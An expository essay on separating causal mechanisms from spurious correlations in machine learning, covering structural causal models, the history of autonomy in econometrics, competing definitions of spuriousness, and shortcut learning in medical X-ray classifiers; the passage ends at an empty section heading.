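# Separating causal mechanisms from spurious signals in real-world data

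## Causal models, mechanisms and environments

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the variables in a system get their values. An ordinary statistical model describes only which values tend to occur together, which is often enough for prediction. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe reasonably well. But a government could not raise the birth rate by increasing the stork population, because there is no direct causal link between the two.

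Most real datasets contain both causal relations, which come from a process that works the same way wherever the data are collected, and spurious ones, which come from local conditions such as the habits of one hospital or the settings of one camera. Training that rewards only accurate prediction does not separate the two, so its predictions can go badly wrong when the setting changes. Economists encountered this problem in the 1930s and 1940s, and machine-learning researchers have since taken it up again. Both groups state it in terms of causal models.

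### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, uses the name structural causal model for a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In symbols:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, called its parents, and Uᵢ is a random term that covers everything the equation leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment, meaning that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation cannot be rearranged as in algebra. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps produce turns the equations into a graph, which is usually assumed to have no path of arrows leading back to its starting point.

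The model also requires the noise terms to be independent of one another. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two quantities are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third causes both. Dependent noise terms would therefore mean that the model lacks a variable.

Three variables are enough for an example:

C := noise with mean 0 and variance 1

Y := C + U

S := a·Y + V

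U and V are independent noises with mean 0 and variance 1, and a is a fixed number. All the noises are normally distributed. The graph is a chain, C → Y → S. For example, C could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and S a score that staff record after examining the patient. The task is to predict Y from C and S. The number a describes how the staff use the scale. A high score goes with severe illness when a = 1 and with mild illness when a = −1.

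Each equation is a mechanism, the process by which a variable's direct causes produce it. One can also write a mechanism as a conditional distribution, P(Xᵢ given PAᵢ), and the product of these conditionals is the joint distribution of all the variables. This product is the causal factorisation. For the example it reads

P(C, Y, S) = P(C) · P(Y given C) · P(S given Y).

Probability theory permits other ways of splitting the same distribution. One of them runs backwards through the chain:

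P(C, Y, S) = P(S) · P(Y given S) · P(C given Y).

Both products are exact, and they imply the same independences because each makes C and S independent given Y. In this example, no amount of data from a single value of a would show which product follows the causal order.

The causal and backward factorisations behave differently when conditions change. Suppose the exposures become more varied, so that the variance of C rises from 1 to 4, while a stays at 1. In the causal factorisation, only P(C) changes. In the backward factorisation, all three factors change: the variance of S goes from 3 to 6, the slope of the line that predicts Y from S goes from 2/3 to 5/6, and the slope that predicts C from Y goes from 1/2 to 4/5. Schölkopf and colleagues call such a factorisation entangled, and they illustrate the point with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude,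 but the relation that gives temperature from altitude should be nearly the same in both, because it reflects the same physics. The relation that gives altitude from temperature is not stable in this way, although it may predict perfectly well within either country.

### Seeing and doing

An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x regardless of its usual causes. To compute its effects, we replace the equation for X with X = x and solve the remaining equations. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into X.

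Setting X to x can give a different result from observing X = x. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. In the example with a = 1, someone who observes a score of S = 3 should expect Y to be 2, because high scores usually come from severe illness. If someone writes a 3 on the chart without examining the patient, that value replaces the equation for S, but Y is still C + U and its expected value is still 0. P(Y given S = 3) and P(Y given do(S = 3)) are therefore different distributions. For C, the two distributions are the same, and the expected value of Y is 3 whether one observes C = 3 or sets C to 3.

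The gap arose for S because S is an effect of Y. It also arises when X and Y share a cause that the analyst has not taken into account, as storks and births might share economic development. Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot reveal the direction of causation. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are equally informative about each other, yet the recommendation is odd because owning the laptop is the reason for wanting the rucksack. A recommendation is an intervention, and data on which products customers buy together are not enough to determine its effect.

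A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise in the variable's equation, but the variable still responds to its causes. For example, a hospital that reverses its scoring scale, so that a goes from 1 to −1, makes a soft intervention on the mechanism of S, even if nobody intended it as an experiment. A shift that happens by itself has the same mathematical form, and the analyst may not know which mechanism it changed.

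### Autonomy

The procedure for do(X = x) assumes that one equation can change while the others hold. Economists named this property autonomy, and the clearest early account of it is Trygve Haavelmo's chapter *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), from *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. Haavelmo imagined testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would give a relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed that was accurate enough to drive by. But the relation would break down as soon as any working part of the car changed, and it would not explain how the car works. It therefore has little autonomy, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal, because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others.

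Haavelmo then expressed the point in equations. A system of m equations can be solved so that each of m variables is a function of quantities given from outside. The solved system and the original describe the data equally well. If one of the original equations changes, the other m − 1 still hold by definition, but in general the whole solved system changes. He called any relation that combines two or more of the original equations *confluent*, and noted that it can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines. The backward factorisation in the example fails for the same reason, because its factors mix several mechanisms.

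He distinguished autonomy, which concerns the hypothetical changes a relation would survive, from persistence, which concerns the changes that actually occur. The throttle relation could persist for years in a car that never breaks down. He also thought that autonomy was a matter of degree, and that no purely logical test could pick out the autonomous system from the many confluent ones derivable from it. That takes knowledge of the subject, and he called the construction of autonomous systems an art.

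Haavelmo took the term from a memorandum that Ragnar Frisch, another Norwegian economist, had written for a 1938 conference in Cambridge. Kawalec's *O źródłach i meta-zasadach wnioskowań przyczynowych*, a Polish study of Haavelmo's case, also places the likely origin of the idea with Frisch. Haavelmo had already applied the idea in a 1943 paper, which, as Pearl recounts, considers a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. To find the effect of the policy, Haavelmo changed the equation for income and kept the equations for consumption and private investment. He also showed in that paper that the coefficient in a structural equation need not equal the regression slope. Pearl interprets the coefficient as how much Y would change in an experiment that controlled X.

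Herbert Simon analysed causal order in papers of 1952 and 1953. The essay *Herbert Simon's Causality* notes that the Swedish Academy called these papers "of particular importance" when it awarded him the economics prize in 1978. Later writers attribute to him an invariance criterion, under which the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified Haavelmo's approach by deleting the equation he had adjusted. From the 1990s Pearl developed this deletion into the do-operator, which does not require the equations to be linear.

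Schölkopf and colleagues restate autonomy for machine learning as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The principle is that changing one mechanism does not change another, and that knowing one mechanism does not help in working out another. For instance, by the second claim, a list of the altitudes of Austrian weather stations should contain no information about how fast the air cools with height. Neither claim is guaranteed to hold in the real world, and some philosophers and economists object to altering a model one equation at a time.

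If mechanisms are autonomous, a change of circumstances need not affect them all. The same group therefore proposes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Several mechanisms can still change together, because autonomy only makes it possible for one to change alone.

Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, formalise the idea as the assumption that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. This is a mild reading of "sparse", since a shift in all mechanisms but one would satisfy it. For two variables, they prove that if X₁ causes X₂ and either mechanism changes, both factors of the backward factorisation change. An analyst who sees one factor change in one factorisation and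 both change in the other can therefore tell which variable is the cause.

The proof also assumes faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise by numerical coincidence. In the example, changing a from 1 to 2 raises the variance of S from 3 to 9 and lowers the slope of Y on S from 2/3 to 4/9, so both backward factors for the pair Y and S change, as the theorem requires. Faithfulness excludes a change from 1 to −1, which reverses the sign of the slope but leaves the variance of S at 3. Only one backward factor changes in that case, the same number as in the causal direction, so counting the changed factors cannot identify which direction is causal.

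### Environments and pooled training

An environment is a setting in which data are collected. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives two examples. One is data from ten countries, where the analyst knows which country each data point came from, and the other is an economic time series cut into blocks of consecutive dates. In a causal model, all environments share one set of equations, and each environment results from interventions on some of those equations. In the running example, each value of a is an environment. The mechanism that produces Y from C is the same in every environment, but the relationship between the signal S and Y depends on the environment.

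A relation is invariant across a set of environments if it is the same in every one of them. Bühlmann applies the term to the distribution of a target given some chosen features. He shows that the target's distribution given its direct causes is invariant if the environments don't change the target's own equation, because that distribution depends only on the function and the noise in the equation. Whether causes can be inferred from invariance is a harder question. In the example, P(Y given C) is invariant, while P(Y given S) and P(Y given C and S) are not. An invariant relation isn't necessarily useful for prediction. As long as only a varies, the overall distribution of Y is also invariant, but predicting from it means always guessing 0.

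The set of environments is part of the definition. Bühlmann distinguishes the environments in the data from a larger class that also includes unobserved ones, such as other countries or future states of the economy. An analyst can check invariance only in the observed environments but needs it to hold across the larger class.

Standard practice in machine learning makes little use of these ideas. Pooled training combines all the data, without recording which environment each example came from, and fits a model by minimizing the average loss. Statistical theory guarantees that suitable algorithms converge on the lowest error any predictor can reach, but only if future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

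Pooling data from different environments can cause problems even when each example is labelled with its environment. Perry and colleagues point out that each pair of environments may differ in only one mechanism, but with enough environments, every mechanism will have changed somewhere. The pooled analysis can then no longer recover the directions of the causal arrows. Their own method compares the environments two at a time.

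### What it costs to use S

Suppose all the training data come from the environment with a = 1, and error is the average squared difference between prediction and target. The best predictor from C alone is C itself, which misses Y by the noise U, so its error is 1.0. In this environment the score S equals Y + V, so it is a second noisy measurement of Y. The best predictor from both features is their average, (C + S)/2, which misses Y by (U − V)/2, so its error is 0.5. Judged by the training data, ignoring S would be a mistake, because it would double the error.

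In an environment with a = −1, S equals −C − U + V, so C cancels out of the predictor (C + S)/2, leaving (V − U)/2. The prediction no longer depends on the cause, and it includes the noise term U with the wrong sign. Its error is C + 1.5U − 0.5V, which has variance 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Guessing 0 for every patient would give an error variance of 2.0, and the predictor that uses C alone still has an error variance of 1.0.

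For any value of a, the error of (C + S)/2 is (a² − 3a + 3)/2. The table compares this with the error of C alone and with the error of a predictor fitted to each environment separately, which is 1/(1 + a²).

| Environment | Error of (C + S)/2 | Error of C alone | Error of a predictor fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| a = 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| a = 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
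| a = −1 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The score is as informative in the environment with a = −1 as in the one with a = 1. A predictor fitted there would be (C − S)/2, again with an error of 0.5. The harm comes from using the relation between S and Y after the mechanism that produced it has changed.

Training on pooled data from both environments can still produce a predictor that relies on S. If nine tenths of the examples come from a = 1 and one tenth from a = −1, the best single linear predictor for the mixture is about 0.73·C + 0.34·S. Pooled training will select this predictor because its average error is 0.73, compared with 1.0 for C alone. However, its error is 0.56 in the larger group and 2.28 in the smaller. With equal shares of the two environments, the best linear predictor is C alone, but only because the values of a are symmetric and the positive and negative relations cancel. If the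 two environments instead have a = 1 and a = 0 in equal shares, S keeps a weight of about 0.29.

Whether to drop S depends on which environments one expects. If a can take any value, every linear predictor that puts weight on S has unbounded error, and using C alone is safest. Bühlmann gives the general result for linear models: the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error over environments where the features can change by any amount but the target's own mechanism stays the same. If a is instead certain to stay between 1 and 2, the predictor (C + S)/2 never has an error above 0.5, and discarding S for the sake of invariance would give up accuracy to guard against a change that never happens.

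## What makes a signal spurious

The score S in the running example predicts illness because illness produces it, and it becomes misleading once staff use the scale differently. Practitioners also call coincidences in small samples, signals that share a cause with the target, and associations that come from the choice of sample *spurious*. These cases have different causal graphs and fail under different changes, and each of the best-known definitions leaves some of them out.

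### Four sources of association

Two variables can be correlated in a sample even if no path connects them in the causal graph. Suppose each of ten patients is equally likely to be ill or well, and a spreadsheet has 1,000 columns of irrelevant yes-or-no entries, each as random as a coin toss. The chance that a given column matches the diagnosis for all ten patients is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one column does is about 62%. With twenty patients, that second chance falls to about 0.1%. *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality* (Moneda, 2021) quotes the statistician G. Udny Yule, who in 1926 described a nonsensical correlation between two time series as "simply a fluke" that would vanish if we could observe both for much longer. More data from the same source will remove a coincidence but not an association that exists in the underlying distribution.

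One such association comes from confounding, in which a third variable causes both the signal and the target (X ← Z → Y). Reichenbach imagined a touring theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. The restaurant's food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on such a night and 0.1 on any other, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with the 2.9% expected if their illnesses were independent.

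The lady's illness is a useful signal of the man's because it raises the probability that he is ill from 17% to 43%. How useful it is depends on how often the restaurants serve tainted food. The 43% would become 72% if the food were tainted on half of all nights, and 10% if it never were. Each actor responds to bad food the same way in all these cases.

Selection can also produce a spurious association. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose there are 500 horror films and 500 romantic comedies, half of each are excellent, and 80% of the romantic comedies and 80% of the excellent horror films reach 100 reviews, while no other horror film does. The dataset then contains 400 romantic comedies, half of them excellent, and 200 horror films, all of them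 excellent. Genre does not predict quality among all 1,000 films, but it does in the dataset. The graph is X → W ← Y, where W is the number of reviews. A variable where two arrows meet is called a collider, and selecting examples by its value makes its causes dependent.

Selection can also distort a causal relation. In the running example with a = 1, the average of Y rises by 1 for every unit of C. If a study admits only patients with a score of exactly 3, the average of Y is (C + 3)/2, which rises by only 1/2 for every unit of C. Moneda makes the general point that filtering the examples by an effect of the target causes even a predictor that uses only the true cause to miss the invariant relation.

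The score S itself has the graph Y → S. Predicting a cause from its effect is called anticausal prediction, as when doctors diagnose a disease from its symptoms. Suppose a disease causes a fever in 90% of people who have it, and 10% of other people have a fever for other reasons. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of those with a fever have it. In a clinic where 1% of the patients have the disease, only 8% of those with a fever do. The disease causes fever in the same way in both clinics, but predicting the disease from a fever also depends on how common the disease is. Unlike coincidence, confounding and selection, this association comes from a direct causal link between the signal and the target.

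### From Pearson to Simon

The statistician Karl Pearson wrote about "spurious correlation" in 1897 as a problem with ratios. Suppose someone measures three bones of the skeleton, groups the measurements at random so that they are independent, and divides the first two in each group by the third. The two ratios will be correlated. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the approximate size of the correlation:

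ρ = v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the relative variations of the three bones (each bone's standard deviation divided by its mean). If they are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If the third bone varies three times as much as each of the others, the correlation is 0.9. A large denominator makes both ratios small, so the denominator acts as their common cause.

Pearson also applied the word "spurious" to mixtures of different groups, in a passage that Pearl quotes on a lecture slide titled *PEARSON’S SHOCK*. For example, suppose there are two equally large groups, and two quantities are independent with variance 1 within each group. Both quantities have a mean of 0 in one group and 2 in the other. In the combined data their correlation is 0.5, because group membership affects both. Pooling data from different environments can create this kind of mixture. Aldrich (1995),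 in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits the two men with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the next century, and with examining several situations in which the inference from a correlation was unsatisfactory.

Reichenbach's common cause principle, that every dependence has a causal explanation, comes from *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. If two events A and B are correlated and neither causes the other, their common cause must make each more probable, and A and B must be independent both when that cause occurs and when it does not. Reichenbach called this independence *screening off*. In the theatre troupe, both actors are ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on a night with tainted food and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on any other night, so the state of the food screens off one illness from the other.

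He used the same idea to separate causes from correlates. On his theory, an event that raises the probability of another is its cause only if no earlier or simultaneous event screens the first off from the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*, he added this condition to rule out spurious correlations. A falling barometer does not count as a cause of storms, because the drop in air pressure screens it off. If the pressure drops but a faulty barometer does not respond, a storm is just as likely.

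Philosophers dispute whether some cases violate the principle. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. The two occur together with probability 0.8, rather than the 0.64 expected if they were independent, so their common cause, the start of the process, does not screen them off. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This is a good objection if the principle is an empirical generalisation, but not if it is supposed to follow from the concept of a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, some common causes do not meet Reichenbach's conditions, and some things that meet them are not common causes.

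A variable in the middle of a causal chain also screens off the variables on either side of it from each other. Suppose the correlation between X and Z is 0.8, the correlation between Z and Y is 0.5, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.4. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the correlation between X and Y disappears once we hold Z fixed. A linear model would give this result if Z caused both X and Y, in which case changing X would not change Y. It would give the same result if X caused Z and Z caused Y, in which case changing X would change Y. In his 1954 paper on spurious correlation, Herbert Simon examined whether linear relations like these persist or disappear when a third variable is introduced. He argued that the problem needs a precise definition of the causal order among the variables.

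### Pearl's definition

In *Causality*, Pearl defines spurious association by a pattern of dependences among observed variables. *Pearls of Causality #9* (2021) sets out the conditions. They use the notion of a context, which is a set of observed variables at particular values and may be empty. X and Y are spuriously associated if they are dependent in some context, and if there are two other variables, Z₁ and Z₂, and two contexts, K₁ and K₂, such that:

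- Z₁ is dependent on X and independent of Y in context K₁;
- Z₂ is dependent on Y and independent of X in context K₂.

In the theatre troupe, Z₁ could be whether the leading lady's child has a cold. The cold predicts the leading lady's illness but not the leading man's. If her illness caused his, the cold would predict his illness too, so this pattern rules out an arrow from her illness to his. A cold in the leading man's family can serve as Z₂ and rule out the opposite arrow. The analyst can then infer a common cause without any record of the food. This inference relies on faithfulness, because effects that happened to cancel exactly would look like independence.

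If X is known to precede Y, one extra variable is enough to show that their association is spurious. X and Y must be dependent in some context, and a third variable Z must be dependent on X but independent of Y in that same context.

Pearl gives a matching definition of a genuine cause. When the time order is known, X is a genuine cause of Y if X precedes Y and there is an earlier variable Z such that Z and Y are dependent in some earlier context but become independent once X is also held fixed. Many pairs of variables satisfy neither definition, so an association that fails the test for a genuine cause is not necessarily spurious. For instance, an analyst who records only X and Y has no third variable to test. Pearl's method therefore also has categories for potential causes, where either X causes Y or a hidden variable causes both, and for links about which the data support no conclusion.

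Pearl's definition covers only one of the four sources of association, confounding. It excludes coincidences because its conditions concern the distribution, not a sample. It also doesn't count the association between the score S and Y as spurious, because Y is a genuine cause of S: exposure C predicts the score but adds nothing once the severity Y is known. A predictor that relies on S can still fail badly in a new hospital.

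Selection is a bigger problem, because it can make a spurious association pass the test for a genuine cause. Suppose that in the film example the studio influences the genre but has no other connection with quality or the number of reviews. Among the films in the dataset, the studio predicts quality, but not once the genre is known. If the genre is settled before the quality, genre passes the test for a genuine cause of quality, even though the two are independent among all films. Pearl's definitions therefore require data without this kind of selection.

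### Causal is not the same as stable

Machine-learning researchers often mean something different by "spurious". Martin Arjovsky and his co-authors, in a 2019 paper that Moneda quotes, call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their definition separates stable relations from unstable ones, whereas Pearl's separates causal relations from non-causal ones. The two distinctions often coincide, but a causal relation can be unstable and a non-causal one can be stable.

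In the running example, the exposure C is causal and stable. The score S is unstable, and it is non-causal because changing it does not change Y. Moneda gives another example of an unstable, non-causal signal, from a collection of news articles about Brazilian football. A player's name is a good clue to which club an article is about because the player belongs to that club, but only until the player transfers.

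A symptom can be a stable signal of a disease without causing it. Suppose the disease that causes fever affects 10% of patients at every hospital, and the rates of fever are as before. Then half the patients with a fever have the disease at every hospital. Similarly, forecasters in any country can rely on a barometer if nobody tampers with its mechanism, although pushing up the mercury would not prevent a storm.

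A cause can also be unstable if its effect varies with something nobody recorded. Suppose 40% of untreated patients recover from an illness. A drug raises the recovery rate to 80% among people with a certain gene variant and lowers it to 20% among everyone else. At a hospital where three quarters of patients carry the variant, 65% of treated patients recover, so the drug appears to help. At a hospital where one quarter carry it, 35% recover, so the drug appears to do harm. Both hospitals have correctly measured the average effect on their own patients.

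| Signal | Does changing it change the target? | Prediction in one environment | Prediction in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, C = 3 | Yes | Average severity 3 | Average severity 3 |
| Drug | Yes | 65% recover | 35% recover |
| Fever, with equal disease rates | No | 50% have the disease | 50% have the disease |
| Score, S = 3 | No | Average severity 2 | Average severity −2 |

The drug example is consistent with Bühlmann's result about direct causes. The gene variant is also a direct cause of recovery, and patients with the same treatment and variant status have the same chance of recovery at both hospitals. But an analyst who has not recorded the variant cannot use that relation. Veitch and colleagues exclude interactions of this kind from one of their theorems, because if a cause relates to the label differently in every domain, it is impossible to learn a predictor that carries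 over to new ones.

Causes are still usually the more reliable predictors when conditions are likely to change, because the relation between a target and all its direct causes depends only on the target's own equation. Fever stays equally informative only if the disease rate and the mechanism that produces fever both stay the same, or change in ways that cancel out. A non-causal association usually depends on several mechanisms, so more kinds of change can disrupt it.

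### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues propose a definition based on stress tests, in which someone changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review should not alter a prediction of the reviewer's sentiment. Let Z be the aspect that should not matter. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, leaving aside cases of probability zero,

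f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This is a property of a predictor, not of a pair of variables. Analysts cannot check it directly because no dataset contains both X(z) and X(z′) for the same example. If they have recorded Z, they can test the property's consequences for the distribution of predictions. Those consequences depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

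When a model predicts a film's star rating Y from the text of a review, the label causes the input, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. The genre Z also shapes the text but should not affect the prediction. Suppose 80% of comedies and 20% of horror films in the data have good ratings, and the word "superb" appears in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones, whatever the genre. A predictor that uses only this word is counterfactually invariant to genre. In both genres, it predicts a good rating for 90% of the films with good ratings and 10% of those with bad ratings. Because more comedies have good ratings, it predicts a good rating for 74% of comedies and 26% of horror films. The testable consequence of counterfactual invariance in this setting is that predictions are independent of Z *given the true label*.

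Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. The input causes the label, because readers vote after reading the text. Z is the review's sentiment. Suppose also that half the products are books, and that books always get positive reviews and other products always get negative ones. Half the reviews in each group are detailed. A review's chance of being voted helpful is 10%, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and another 40 if it is about a book. A predictor that uses only detail is invariant to sentiment. It predicts "helpful" for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so its predictions are independent of Z.

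But among the reviews that readers found helpful, 64% of positive reviews and 83% of negative ones are detailed. A helpful negative review did not have the advantage of being about a book, so it is more likely to have received its votes because of its detail. The helpfulness label is a collider, so conditioning on it makes detail and sentiment dependent.

Each of these tests would reject the right predictor if applied to the other problem. This matters for training, because Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that pushes the model towards the relevant kind of independence. They warn that the wrong penalty may fail to encourage invariance or discard more information than necessary.

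The source of the association also matters. If the input causes the label, and Z and the label are associated through selection rather than confounding, the predictions should be independent of Z given the label, as in the film example. This result requires the association to be *purely spurious*, meaning that once Z is known, the part of the input that Z does not affect is enough to predict the label.

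Passing the right test does not prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant. For example, if changing the genre raised the prediction for half the reviews and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the overall distribution of predictions might stay the same even though every individual prediction changed.

The direction of causation between an image and its label is not always obvious. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, assume that an image causes its label, because annotators choose the label by looking at the image. They define a feature as non-spurious if it is a sufficient cause of the label. Adding a dog's face to a picture would lead annotators to label it as a dog, but adding grass would not. This definition suits labels that people assign by looking at images, but it would not suit every medical dataset. When a radiologist labels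 an X-ray by looking at it, the image causes the label, whereas a label from a biopsy represents the disease, which is a cause of the image.

Counterfactual invariance can also reduce accuracy. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant predictor in any domain with the same causal graph and label distribution, even if the confounding or selection differs. But a non-invariant predictor may be more accurate in all of these domains. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment cannot use the detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail is useful in every domain.

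### Does "spurious" depend on the analyst's purpose?

Veitch and colleagues say each analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. Using genre to predict a film's rating might be reasonable in one application and not in another. Moneda takes a similar view of a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The snow was spurious only relative to a particular task and dataset. A system that sorts photographs from a single archive, where wolves always appear in snow, could use it without trouble.

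The analyst's purpose affects the choice of target and range of environments, but once these are chosen, whether a signal is spurious is still a matter of fact. For example, an analyst may decide to predict disease from fever in clinics where the disease rate runs from 1% to 50%. Across those clinics, the proportion of feverish patients who have the disease varies from 8% to 90%. That variation is a fact about the process that generates the data, whatever the analyst's purpose.

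This reply works for stability and for Pearl's definition, which does not mention purposes. It works less well for counterfactual invariance, because the analyst also has to choose Z, and may choose it for reasons unrelated to prediction. Veitch and colleagues note that when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to an existing criterion called counterfactual fairness. A lender might be required to ignore sex even if its relation to repayment were the same in every environment. The objection to using sex would then be moral or legal, and no fact about the data-generating process could refute it.

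For a learner that has to work in new environments, a spurious signal is best understood as a feature that predicts the target in some environments but is not part of the mechanism the learner is meant to learn. Which mechanism that is depends on the analyst's purpose. A doctor diagnosing a disease needs to know how it produces fever, so fever is not spurious for that task, but one hospital's charting habits would be. Once the purpose is fixed, whether a particular feature reflects the disease or the habits is a factual question, although a single dataset often cannot answer it.

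## Why real datasets mix mechanisms with spurious signals

Every example in a dataset comes from a particular place, time and instrument. A chest X-ray shows the patient's lungs, but its pixels also depend on the make of the scanner, how the technician positioned the patient and how the software compressed the file. Pneumonia clouds the lungs in much the same way everywhere, whereas scanners and software vary between hospitals. If hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is among their patients, traces of the hospital in the image become a spurious signal of the disease.

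Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, illustrate the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. Red arrows give away the solutions in one book, and handwritten notes do so in the other. These markings come from each copy's history and have nothing to do with the rules of chess. A reader who follows them will solve every puzzle in both books, including ones they have not tried yet, but will not be able to solve the puzzles in a third book without markings. A reader who learns chess will be able to solve the puzzles in all three. Both readers would get the same scores on the first two books, and learning chess takes much longer.

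### A network that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-documented case of this problem. The researchers trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, and used X-rays from a third, in Indiana, as an outside test. The label was positive for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Part of this difference arose because most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling may also have contributed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

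A separate network, trained to identify the hospital system instead of the disease, correctly classified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pneumonia network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined test was easier because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the positive images and NIH supplied 80% of the negative ones, so recognising the hospital is enough to put most pairs in the right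 order. A ranking that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

The network had learned more than the hospital's identity, since that alone would give an AUC of 0.5 within each hospital. But a single hospital can contain several environments. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so even the AUC of 0.805 may partly reflect recognition of the department. The emergency department's files had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

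### Entangled labels and entangled measurements

A mechanism and a spurious signal can be entangled in the labels, meaning that both predict the label in the same examples, so a learner can get the right answers from either. They can also be entangled in the measurements if both affect the same recorded quantities, such as the pixels of an image, so nobody can remove one by deleting a column. Many real datasets have both problems.

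Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built datasets in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, an extreme case of entangled labels. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined this practice in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. In their own version, 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific publications and other websites, and 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. Networks trained on these images lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

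Knowing the source of each image would not have solved this problem. Some training methods push a network to ignore any feature that reveals the source, but here the signs of COVID-19 also reveal the source, because only one source contains patients with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, where positive and negative cases came from the same region, but these networks still did well on new images from their own dataset and poorly on images from elsewhere.

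In the running example, C and S are entangled in the labels but not in the measurements, because each has its own column. An analyst who distrusts the score can delete it. Suppose instead that the dataset contains only these two columns:

M₁ = C + S

M₂ = C − S

Together, M₁ and M₂ contain the same information as C and S. With a = 1, the best predictor of Y is M₁/2, which equals the old predictor (C + S)/2 and has the same error of 0.5. It ignores M₂. The stable predictor, C, is now (M₁ + M₂)/2. Deleting either column would make C impossible to recover, and a list of the columns a model uses would not show whether it relies on the score.

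An analyst who knew the formulas for M₁ and M₂ could undo the mixing with a little algebra, but nobody has such formulas for the pixels of an X-ray. Covering the obvious clues does not work either. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones. It changed lung opacity, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the side markers and image borders.

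### One distribution, several causal models

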